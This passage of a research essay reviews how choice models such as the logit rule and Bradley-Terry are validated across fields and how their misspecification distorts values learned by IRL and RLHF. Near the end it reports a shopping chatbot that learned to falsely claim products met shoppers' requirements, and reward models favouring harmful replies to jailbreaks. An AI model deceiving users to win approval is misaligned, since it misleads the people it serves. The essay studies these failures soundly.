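| KitKat over Fruit Snacks | 71.5% | 61% |
| M&M's over Fruit Snacks | 47.5% | 58% |

Every prediction is off by about 10 percentage points, and the model ranks M&M's below Fruit Snacks although most people preferred M&M's. Yet it gives the actual choices a typical probability of 54%, and no model could do better than 55% without knowing who was choosing. Comparing the predicted and actual shares for each pair would expose the problem, but testing the model on new people from the same population wouldn't, because their choices would produce nearly the same score.

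External validation can catch errors that affect all the original data, such as survey participants overstating what they would pay. But it doesn't identify which assumption failed, and a model can forecast accurately because its errors cancel, as may have happened with BART. The model's implications therefore still need to be tested even when its forecast succeeds.

### Audits of transport research

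Parady, Ory and Walker (2020), in *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation*, examined transport studies published between 2014 and 2018. They counted a study as validated if the researchers tested their model on data they had not used to fit it. Internal validation used another sample from the same population, usually obtained by splitting the data. External validation used data from another time or place, or data collected in another way.

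| What the study reported | Share of 226 articles |
|---|---|
| Goodness of fit | 92% |
| Results relevant to policy, such as the value of travel time | 64.6% |
| Any validation | 18.1% |
| Internal validation | 14.2% |
| External validation | 4% |

The last figure amounts to about nine articles. Some researchers may have run checks without reporting them, so these figures could understate how much checking they did. The figures also don't show how many of the validated models passed.

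Some researchers object that they want to understand travel behavior, not predict it. Parady replies that validation matters for them too, because an overfitted model also gives misleading estimates of what influences people. The objection is stronger against external validation, because tastes can differ between cities without making the estimates for either city wrong.

*Size Matters* (Parady and Axhausen, 2022), a companion review, covered 95 articles drawn at random from 283 on how people choose destinations, routes and means of travel. Unlike the earlier review, it included studies based on hypothetical choices. In 39% of the articles, the researchers interpreted only whether each weight was positive or negative. That can show that people dislike waiting, but not how much they would pay to avoid it.

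None of the articles considered statistical power, the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. This omission matters because tests of IIA, as Luce warned, need very large samples.

In *Check yourself before you wreck yourself*, Brathwaite (2018) looked at whether textbooks teach readers to check for underfitting, where a model misses patterns in the data used to estimate it, as Bradley-Terry does with the snacks. Only one of the 90 sections in Kenneth Train's textbook described a general check, and it worked only for mixed logits. An older textbook by Moshe Ben-Akiva and Steven Lerman described a general check in one of its 78 sections. Two textbooks are weak evidence about a field, but many choice modelers learned from them.

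Brathwaite proposes simulating choices from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. He tried this on a well-known study by David Brownstone and Train, in which 4,654 households chose among six vehicles with different fuels and body types. The logit model passed the usual inspection, since almost all of its weights were statistically significant and none had an obviously wrong sign. Its overall log-likelihood also looked normal next to the simulated ones. More detailed comparisons for particular vehicles and groups of households showed patterns that the model had missed, and accounting for them substantially changed the policy conclusions.

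### Audits of choice surveys

Health economists use choice surveys to learn, for example, how patients weigh a treatment's benefits against its risks. Soekhai, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*, reviewed 301 such studies from 2013 to 2017 and compared them with earlier reviews:

| | 2001–2008 | 2009–2012 | 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies reviewed | 114 | 179 | 301 |
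| Tested external validity | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Tested transitivity | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Tested consistency when the set of options grew or shrank | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Used a mixed logit | 6 | 45 | 118 |

Over these 17 years, 10 of 594 studies compared their results with behavior outside the survey. Many of the recent papers gave so little detail that Soekhai and colleagues couldn't tell whether their authors had checked IIA.

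Researchers more often tested the participants. In the latest period, 17% of the health studies included a question in which one option was clearly better, to see whether people would choose it. Another common test repeats an earlier question. Attentive people can pass both tests and still violate IIA, and the tests may not identify inattentive people well. In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, Jonker, Roudijk and Maas used four new surveys to compare both tests with a statistical measure of how well the fitted model predicted each person's answers. Both tests did considerably worse than that measure in all but one scenario.

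In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues searched several fields for studies that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. They found 57: 18 in consumer economics, 15 in environmental economics, 14 in transport and 10 in health. They describe these as a small fraction of all choice experiments but don't give a percentage.

The comparisons in health often found little bias, while those in transport and consumer research often found a lot. In several fields, researchers found that surveys wrongly predicted how much people would pay in total, or how many would buy at all, but not how they traded one attribute against another. A choice survey may therefore be a better guide to which features people want than to whether they will buy the product.

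Even these tests were mostly weaker than a comparison with everyday behavior. In a companion paper, Haghani and colleagues sorted the comparisons by how realistic the benchmark was. The most common benchmark, used in 39 studies, was another choice experiment in which some answers had real consequences. Only seven used choices people had made in ordinary life without researchers influencing them, and such data don't exist for products that aren't on sale yet.

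We can't tell from these figures what share of conjoint studies in marketing have been compared with sales, because the 18 consumer studies are a count of tests with no total to divide by. Companies also have little reason to publish the comparisons they make privately. Schramm (2025), in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, describes conjoint studies as typically hypothetical, more than 40 years after Louviere and Woodworth introduced the choice-based version.

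### Machine learning

The audits don't cover recommender systems, inverse reinforcement learning or RLHF, and a handful of famous papers would be a poor basis for estimating how often those fields checked their assumptions. For inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF, it would be especially useful to know what share of papers used simulated people, because a simulated person usually follows the choice model the researcher programmed.

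Machine learning researchers probably do more hold-out validation than transport researchers. Parady calls cross-validation the norm in machine learning, and the Netflix Prize depended on hidden ratings. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe agreement with held-out judgments as the most common way to evaluate reward models, but object that a single score can hide conflicts between annotators. They also mention a benchmark that tests whether a reward model's scores stay the same when an answer is reworded without changing its meaning, though this doesn't test whether people follow the logit rule.

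In inverse reinforcement learning, it is harder to say what a correct result would be. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, explain that comparing the learned reward function directly with the true one isn't useful, because rescaling a reward function leaves the best behavior unchanged. Comparing behavior has its own problem, since one different action may matter a great deal. They describe a measure that avoids both problems,

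$$\text{error}=\left\lVert V^{\pi_E}-V^{\hat\pi_E}\right\rVert ,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\hat\pi_E$ is the policy learned from the demonstrations, and each $V$ is the value a policy earns under the true reward function. The error is zero if both policies are equally good from every starting point. The measure works well in a simulation, where the programmer wrote the reward function, but nobody can calculate it for a taxi driver.

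### What the tests changed

The table lists an early serious test in each field, though not necessarily the first.

| Case | Source of the assumption | Reason given | Early serious test | Effect on the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Luce's axiom | People narrow down options in stages | Choices between gambles, 1961 | Rival models appeared; Luce kept the axiom as a standard of rationality |
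| Econometrics | Luce's rule | Consumers are consistent but analysts see only part of their tastes | BART ridership, 1975 | Little; the objection about similar options led to the nested logit |
| Conjoint analysis | Conjoint measurement, then McFadden's logit | It could describe complex purchases | Shop sales, 2002 | None clear; simple and flexible models did about equally well |
| Star ratings | Similar to mental testing | A rating is a true feeling plus error | Repeated film ratings, 1995 | Little; companies later moved to behavioral data, partly for business reasons |
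| Clicks | Search research and maximum likelihood | Each person needs a consistent ranking | Eye tracking, 2005 | Search researchers corrected for position; BPR still counted unseen items as rejected |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Bayesian statistics and maximum entropy | Convenience, or adding the fewest assumptions | Taxi routes, 2008 | It favored maximum entropy over another version of the logit rule |
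| Video clips | Bradley-Terry and Luce-Shepard | Reward can be read as a hidden cause of judgments | The delivery van game, 2022 | None clear; language model projects had already stopped summing rewards |
| Language models | The video clip system and learning to rank | Earlier systems had used it | Anthropic's check of the predicted curve, 2022 | None; the curve matched well on average |

Psychologists tested these assumptions, and the other fields did so to some extent. Most of the assumptions eventually got a serious test, but the results rarely changed the default. In econometrics, arguments had more influence than data. Brownstone and Train, for example, turned to models without IIA because they considered the property unrealistic, and Brathwaite notes that they held this view before seeing any data. They may well have been right, but their reasoning was more like Debreu's thought experiment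 than a test.

### Why checks are uncommon

The logit rule is easy to calculate, which helps explain why researchers adopted it, but not why so few validated their models. Splitting a data set in two takes almost no effort, yet only 14.2% of the transport studies reported internal validation. In health economics, the mixed logit's share rose from 5% to 39% between the first and last periods in the table, while tests of transitivity became rarer. Researchers who use a mixed logit have less need to test IIA, but its additional parameters increase the risk of overfitting.

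Success at prediction is a better explanation for the lack of checks in machine learning. Lambert and colleagues write that developers consider a reward model good if it leads to good results in the task it is used for. This is a sensible way to judge a product, but Knox and colleagues showed in simulations that systems can perform well with a wrong account of human judgment. Success can't explain the lack of checks in transport, because few researchers there measured how well their models predicted. Parady adds that researchers rarely evaluate policies based on academic models, so modelers don't find out how wrong they were.

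A third explanation is that nobody can observe value directly, which seriously hinders external validation, especially for goods that don't exist yet. But researchers can test transitivity or IIA without knowing anyone's true values, because both concern patterns in the choices themselves. When researchers need a known reward, they can sometimes create one, as Knox and colleagues did by teaching people a game, though people may judge a game with a stated score differently from an answer to a personal question.

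A fourth explanation, from Lambert and colleagues, is that RLHF inherited ideas from several fields without the debates that went with them. They trace the idea of weighing outcomes from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasure and pain to modern utility theory. They trace the methods for maximizing reward to control theory, where engineers usually have a clear definition of success, such as using the least energy. In their view, the main risk came from applying these methods to language, where values are vaguer and differ from person to person. They also observe that RLHF papers seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, although it addresses a closely related problem, and attribute this to RLHF having developed through engineering.

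This account fits the language model projects fairly well, since they mostly cited earlier systems for their formula and didn't discuss the experiments that had counted against it. It fits less well for Rendle and colleagues, who didn't take the logit rule from choice theory, and for marketers, who knew about the axioms of conjoint measurement before they stopped testing them. The move to language, which Lambert and colleagues see as the main source of risk, also removed one doubtful assumption, that people add up rewards.

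The borrowing explanation fits econometrics least well. Economists adopted both Luce's rule and the criticism of it, and they developed a formal test of IIA. Transport researchers inherited the rule, the criticism and the test, but few reported any validation.

Professional custom may explain the pattern better. Parady and Axhausen write that journal reviewers demand fit statistics when authors leave them out, and 92% of the articles in the earlier review reported them. Parady contrasts this with machine learning, where cross-validation is expected, and complains that transport researchers lack shared data sets and emphasize new models more than testing old ones. Hold-out validation may have become routine in machine learning, while tests of IIA did not, because a researcher can hold out part of almost any data set, but testing IIA properly usually means collecting new choices.

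## What a wrong choice model does to the values learned

A choice model can predict every decision a person makes and still be wrong about what that person values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who already knows what someone would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help. The observer has to divide the behavior $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner serves as the choice model and contains all the person's skills, mistakes and biases. A pair fits the behavior if $p(R)=\pi$.

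Any reward function can be part of a fitting pair, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. A woman who cycles to work every day may want to get there, or she may want to stay at home but consistently choose badly. If an assistant knows only her behavior, then whatever it does, there is some reward function that fits under which its loss would be at least half the largest possible.

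The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both $p$ and $R$. Any fitting pair contains a description of the behavior, since applying $p$ to $R$ produces $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. But three absurd pairs need only a few lines of code beyond a description of $\pi$:

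- The person values nothing and does $\pi$ regardless.
- The person values each action in $\pi$ for its own sake and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person dislikes each action in $\pi$ and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be. A realistic pair needs more information, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. So a preference for simplicity would favor the absurd pairs.

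Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the claim about realistic pairs but don't prove it. Their main evidence is that people disagree about what counts as rational, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgments, so behavior alone doesn't seem to settle the matter. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic pair is the shortest. Another of their results doesn't depend on which pairs are realistic. If $(p,R)$ fits, so does a pair with the reward function $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before applying $p$. The reversal adds almost nothing to the program, so in any ordinary language, choosing the shortest program doesn't reliably distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

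One objection to the theorem is that people routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which did not come from observation alone. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behavior, and the observer has to assume when people report their values correctly. The theorem therefore rules out learning values from behavior alone, but not from behavior plus assumptions. The logit rule is one such assumption, and the practical question is how much harm it does when it is wrong.

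### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to assume less about how people choose in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that attributes the missed deadline to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

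They trained a neural network to act as the planner. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward function for some tasks, or that the person is reasonably good at all of them. The second of these alternatives rules out the reversed pair, because a person who is reasonably good at a task isn't aiming for the opposite of what they achieve. The network first learns to predict behavior from rewards. For a new task, the observer can then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the network reproduces the person's behavior.

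The results on simulated people with various biases were mixed. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy far outweighed the benefit. Better networks might reduce the loss, but the method would still need to assume that people plan alike across tasks. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

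### Good predictions from the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describe several ways a wrong model of a person leads a system to infer the wrong values. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes they knew it was closed concludes that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, a system with no model of forgetting concludes that they meant to keep resetting it.

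Their most detailed example is a simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and the system tries to infer how much she values having it done. If the system assumes that she plans well apart from logit noise, then after she has relaxed for six days it assigns a very high probability that finishing is worth less to her than avoiding the work. When she finally does the task, its estimate returns to about where it started, because it now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, never assigns a high probability that Alice doesn't care.

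Ordinary measures of fit may favor the wrong explanation. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model in which they enjoy the job can give a 99% probability to another day of it and be badly wrong only once. A model that includes the goal but gives each day's action a probability of 94% has a lower log-likelihood. But if a shortcut to the goal opens up, the first model will wrongly predict that the person will keep doing the boring job.

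Changing the situation doesn't always help. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behavior in a wide range of imagined situations, but they argue that an assistant still shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. Their argument relies on the judgment that an addiction is not one of Bob's values. Most people would probably agree, but this is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it can't be inferred from any amount of data on Bob's smoking.

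### Errors that leave the reward usable

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the assumed model of human choice an observer can tolerate. They assumed unlimited data, so any error in the learned reward function comes from that model. The table shows when the learned reward function is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and when it is guaranteed to rank all policies in the same order.

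| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Only if the model is exactly right | Not even if the model is right |
| Logit rule, as used by Ramachandran and Amir | If the person's most likely action is always the best one | If only the amount of noise is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | For some other errors, with no simple description | If only the weight on entropy is wrong |

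The logit rule is thus much safer than assuming perfection, but the guarantee about optimal policies is limited. Suppose three actions have values of 3, 2 and 1, and a person takes them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. The logit rule correctly identifies the best action but ranks the worst above the middle one. An assistant using this ranking will do no harm as long as the best action is available, but will take the worst action if it isn't.

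Even this guarantee fails when a bias leads people to choose an inferior action most often. In Kwon and colleagues' example, people who want to maximize their average winnings still choose the certain \$100.

A wrong noise setting does no harm here because it multiplies every gap in value by the same number. But when a system combines several kinds of feedback, as in Ghosal and colleagues' study, a wrong setting can give one kind too much weight.

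None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor. A reward function can include the payments $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ without changing behavior, but only for the right $\gamma$. If the observer assumes $\gamma_1$ and the person's true factor is $\gamma_2$, then

$$\gamma_1h(s')-h(s)=\big[\gamma_2h(s')-h(s)\big]+(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,h(s').$$

The part in brackets is harmless, but the last term is a real bonus for reaching $s'$. If the discount factors are 0.991 and 0.990 and $h(s')$ is 10,000, the bonus is 10. The observed behavior places no limit on $h$, so even a tiny error in $\gamma$ can leave a large bonus.

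In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later measured how far the learned reward function can be from the true one. Their distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the rankings are opposite. With any error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions, however small, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

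Small errors in the observed behavior can be just as serious. Under the logit rule, people choose option A 50.25% of the time if there is a gap of 0.01 in its favor, and 49.75% of the time if the same gap favors B, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. This matters little if people choose evenly because they hardly care, but it matters more if they care a great deal and can't tell which option is better.

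These are worst-case results, and they don't show that typical errors are this large. Skalse and Abate suggest that considering fewer reward functions might rule out the extreme cases, as long as the true one is still among them.

### How much a small error costs

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also found a bad case. They proved that when actions vary continuously, any data set could have come from a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong. But the proof changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the data set, and a real bias is unlikely to be limited to those actions.

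They then found a condition that limits the damage. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the reward function. The log-probability of every action, under both the true and the assumed model, must curve downward by at least some amount $c$ as $\theta$ changes. If $\theta^*$ is the value inferred with the true model $\pi^*$, and $\tilde\theta$ the value inferred with the assumed model $\tilde\pi$, then

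$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The KL gap is an average over the situations the person actually encounters. The bound is on the squared error, so cutting this gap to a quarter halves the bound on the typical error. The condition is roughly that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

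They tested the idea with simulated biases and with ten people playing a lunar landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play toward how these people actually played, the inferred reward became more accurate, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large one in the reward. But the only unknown in the reward function was a single number, the position of the landing pad, which left little room for hidden errors.

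The two groups disagree mainly about what an observer can assume. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function. This assumption rules out the arbitrary terms $h$ that cause the problem with discount factors. Skalse and Abate object that it is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions, because two reward functions with very small values can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that a new environment can magnify a small error in the reward.

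Their bound for a wrong discount factor is also very loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and a discount factor of 0.90 mistaken for 0.89, it allows a KL gap of about 9, which would be like giving people's actual choices 1/9,000 of their true probability. The experiments are therefore better evidence for optimism than the bound. They suggest that improving the human model helps when the reward function has only a few unknowns, but they provide little evidence about a reward model with billions of parameters.

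### When mistakes are informative

Irrational behavior can make values easier to learn. If a shopper always chooses the better of two products, an observer can learn which is better but not by how much. If the shopper makes mistakes more often when the products are close in value, an observer who knows how the mistakes arise can also learn the size of the difference.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with different biases and found that, when the observer used the right model of the bias, some biases hindered reward inference and others helped it. Wrongly assuming the logit rule did far more damage than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person who looks only a few steps ahead may head for a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the logit rule concludes that the nearby reward can't be worth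 much less than the distant one.

### Pooling people who disagree

A choice model can also be wrong when every individual is consistent but the data combine people with different values. Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A 60% majority prefers A to each of the other answers. But if we fit Bradley-Terry to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, B gets the highest score.

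| Pair | Actual share | Share in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

This happens because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones:

$$\sum_{j\ne i}P(i\text{ over }j)=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_i-v_j)}} .$$

An answer with a higher score always has a larger sum on the right, so the scores must be in the same order as the totals on the left, which are 1.4 for B, 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C. Without C, A would lead B by 60 to 40. Including C puts B ahead of A, even though nobody prefers C to B.

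B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last. The problem is that the developers have adopted a voting rule without deciding to. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when annotators compare all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks any number of options by average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count. They trace the problem to hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging or which instructions they followed.

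They illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If including this information makes a response worth 1 unit less to 80% of users and 20 units more to the other 20%, it adds 3.2 units on average. But responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

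Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry ranks options by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option, except under some unusual noise distributions. They also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, however many comparisons people make. Even a correct ranking by average value can let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

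The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% who prefer A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would win.

### What the fitted scores recover

The ranking depends on how often people compare each pair as well as on what they prefer. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyzed what happens when no set of scores can reproduce the data. Bradley-Terry then finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears. In the pooling example, A regains first place if people compare B with C less than a third as often as they compare each of the other pairs, so developers could change the winner just by changing how often they ask about each pair.

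Pukdee and colleagues also give an exact condition for Bradley-Terry to fit. The preference probabilities must be the same as if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers were drawn independently from two separate sources. An answer's score is then $\ln(p_+/p_-)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected sources produce it. If developers create the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent. Bradley-Terry may then fit badly, but not necessarily, because dependent answers can still produce preference probabilities that meet the condition.

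One simulation distorted the choices so that no scores could fit them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about as accurate as those learned from undistorted choices, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the undistorted choices. More data brings the learned scores closer to the best-fitting ones, but even those can't fit the distorted choices exactly.

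Data from the wrong comparisons may not help much either. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets, then tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. Models trained on two sets that emphasize safety ranked 74% and 75% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 82% for a model trained on UltraFeedback itself. The safety sets contained less information about the differences that mattered in the test. Another reward model supplied the test's correct answers, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

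### From prediction to optimization

In that simulation the model predicted choices poorly but learned the right scores, so a system that maximized them would have done no harm. A model can also predict choices well but learn scores that do harm when maximized. Suppose a reward model is accurate except for one answer in 1,000, which it rates above all the good ones because annotators overlook its flaw. A test on random answers will almost never reveal the problem. A system that generates 1,000 answers and returns the one with the highest score will return a flawed answer 63% of the time.

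Optimization can also turn a modest error into a nearly certain choice. In the pooling example, suppose a language model starts out equally likely to give each answer, and developers train it on the fitted scores with the usual KL penalty. If $\beta$ is 1, the model gives B 51% of the time and A 38% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it gives B about 95% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A.

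Siththaranjan and colleagues found a real case in Anthropic's public preference data. Annotators chose the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, but a reward model trained on both isn't given the criterion used in each comparison. They tested reward models on ordinary helpfulness comparisons and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

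| Training data | Correct on helpfulness | Preferred the harmful reply to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The model trained on both was nearly as accurate on helpfulness as the one trained on helpfulness alone, but it still scored the harmful reply higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. Training a chatbot to maximize its scores would encourage those replies, and attackers search for such prompts. The Borda count may not be the main cause, since a score based on average value would also have to trade helpfulness against harm. But the missing context does seem to matter. When the researchers trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each reply and compared replies by the low end of that range, the harmful reply scored higher on only 13.4% of the jailbreaks, and accuracy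 on helpfulness was still 66.2%.

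## What alignment teams can do about the choice model

Siththaranjan and colleagues could find the jailbreak problem because Anthropic had kept its helpfulness comparisons separate from its harm comparisons. A wrong choice model is harder to detect in most preference data. A team that wants to check its choice model has to collect some data for that purpose, preferably before it trains a reward model.

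### Testing the formula before fitting it

The basic test takes three answers to one prompt and has people judge all three pairs. Suppose that 100 people judge each pair, and that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C 75% of the time each. The logit rule says that log odds add, so the quantity to check is

$$D=L_{AB}+L_{BC}-L_{AC},\qquad L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which should be zero apart from chance. Here every $L$ is 1.10, so $D$ is 1.10 too. The variance of each $L$ is roughly one over the votes for one answer plus one over the votes for the other, or $1/75+1/25=0.053$. Since different people judge each pair, the variances add:

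$$\text{SE}(D)=\sqrt{3\times0.053}=0.40,\qquad \frac{D}{\text{SE}(D)}\approx2.7 .$$

If the rule were right, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. An audit of this size has just under an 80% chance of detecting a failure this severe at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a milder failure with the same probability takes many more judgments, about 680 per pair if A really beats C 85% of the time.

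The 300 judgments also concern only one prompt. A team could instead use 50 prompts with 20 judgments per pair on each, or 3,000 in all. It shouldn't pool the votes into overall percentages, because mixing easy and hard prompts can break the logit rule even if the rule holds on each prompt. It should estimate $D$ within each prompt and average the results. Before anyone votes, it should use an existing reward model to fix which answer counts as A, B or C. If the rule fails in a similar way on every prompt, this design has about an 80% chance of detecting that A beats C 86% of the time instead of 90%.

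Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000. If each judgment cost $5, the audit would use 3% of that.

Public votes allow a similar test on a far larger scale. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. In general, the log odds between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, which turns a predicted 70% into 76%. The ratio was 1.26 for different sizes of one model and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Shared features are the likely reason, as in Rumelhart and Greeno's celebrity experiment.

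*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) also rejects the hypothesis that a single score per model generated Arena's votes, and suggests limited attention as a cause. But limited attention should make near-copies harder to tell apart, and Bakshi and colleagues found the opposite.

Both analyses score whole language models across many prompts and voters, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Bakshi's team looked for the same effect in the summaries Stiennon and colleagues collected. Log odds between summaries from the same system were 1.17 times as large as predicted, but the effect didn't appear in the training portion alone, so it is uncertain whether reward models have this problem. More data of the usual kind won't resolve this uncertainty. *LFQA-HP-1M* contains 1.3 million human comparisons, but its transitivity test covers only AI judges.

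If the audit finds a failure, the team still has to find out whether people contradict themselves or disagree with each other, which it can do by asking some of them the same question again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found such repeats in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a second data set, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time, though this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts.

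The more inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper treats this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data. Part of the link may come from the limits of the rating scale, because someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing the lenient annotators could discard a real opinion. The paper leaves open whether such filtering improves reward models.

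A team that asks people to choose among three or more answers should also test IIA. Suppose A and B are equally popular and C is a near-copy of B, as with the red and blue buses. If B and C split B's votes, adding C doubles the odds of A over B. With 200 people choosing between A and B and another 200 choosing among all three, that is a shift of 3.1 standard errors in the log odds.

Real shifts in log odds may be much smaller than the 0.69 in the example. When Bakshi's team ran this test on four AI judges, adding a near-copy instead of an unrelated answer changed the log odds by an average of 0.10. Within single prompts, the average change was 0.03, which could have been due to chance. Detecting a shift of 0.10 in people would take nearly 8,000 choices from each set, so the test is practical with people only for large failures.

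### Comparing approval with outcomes

People can follow the logit rule perfectly and still approve of bad advice. To catch that, a team has to compare their judgments with a different kind of evidence.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a shopping assistant. The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given right after a conversation and another on ratings given after the shopper had learned more about how the purchase turned out. A language model played the shopper during training, and 200 people then tried the chatbots. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. Participants rated the service, found out whether what they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable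 purchase, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. Comparing first impressions would have missed this, because the immediate ratings hardly differed. The experiment suited the method because the experimenters assigned each shopper's goal and could check within minutes whether it was met. Career advice may take years to prove right or wrong. For such cases, Liang and colleagues propose simulating the consequences with a language model that doesn't see the chatbot's advice. The chatbot then can't raise its score by making people too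 optimistic, although an inaccurate simulation can still reward the wrong behavior.

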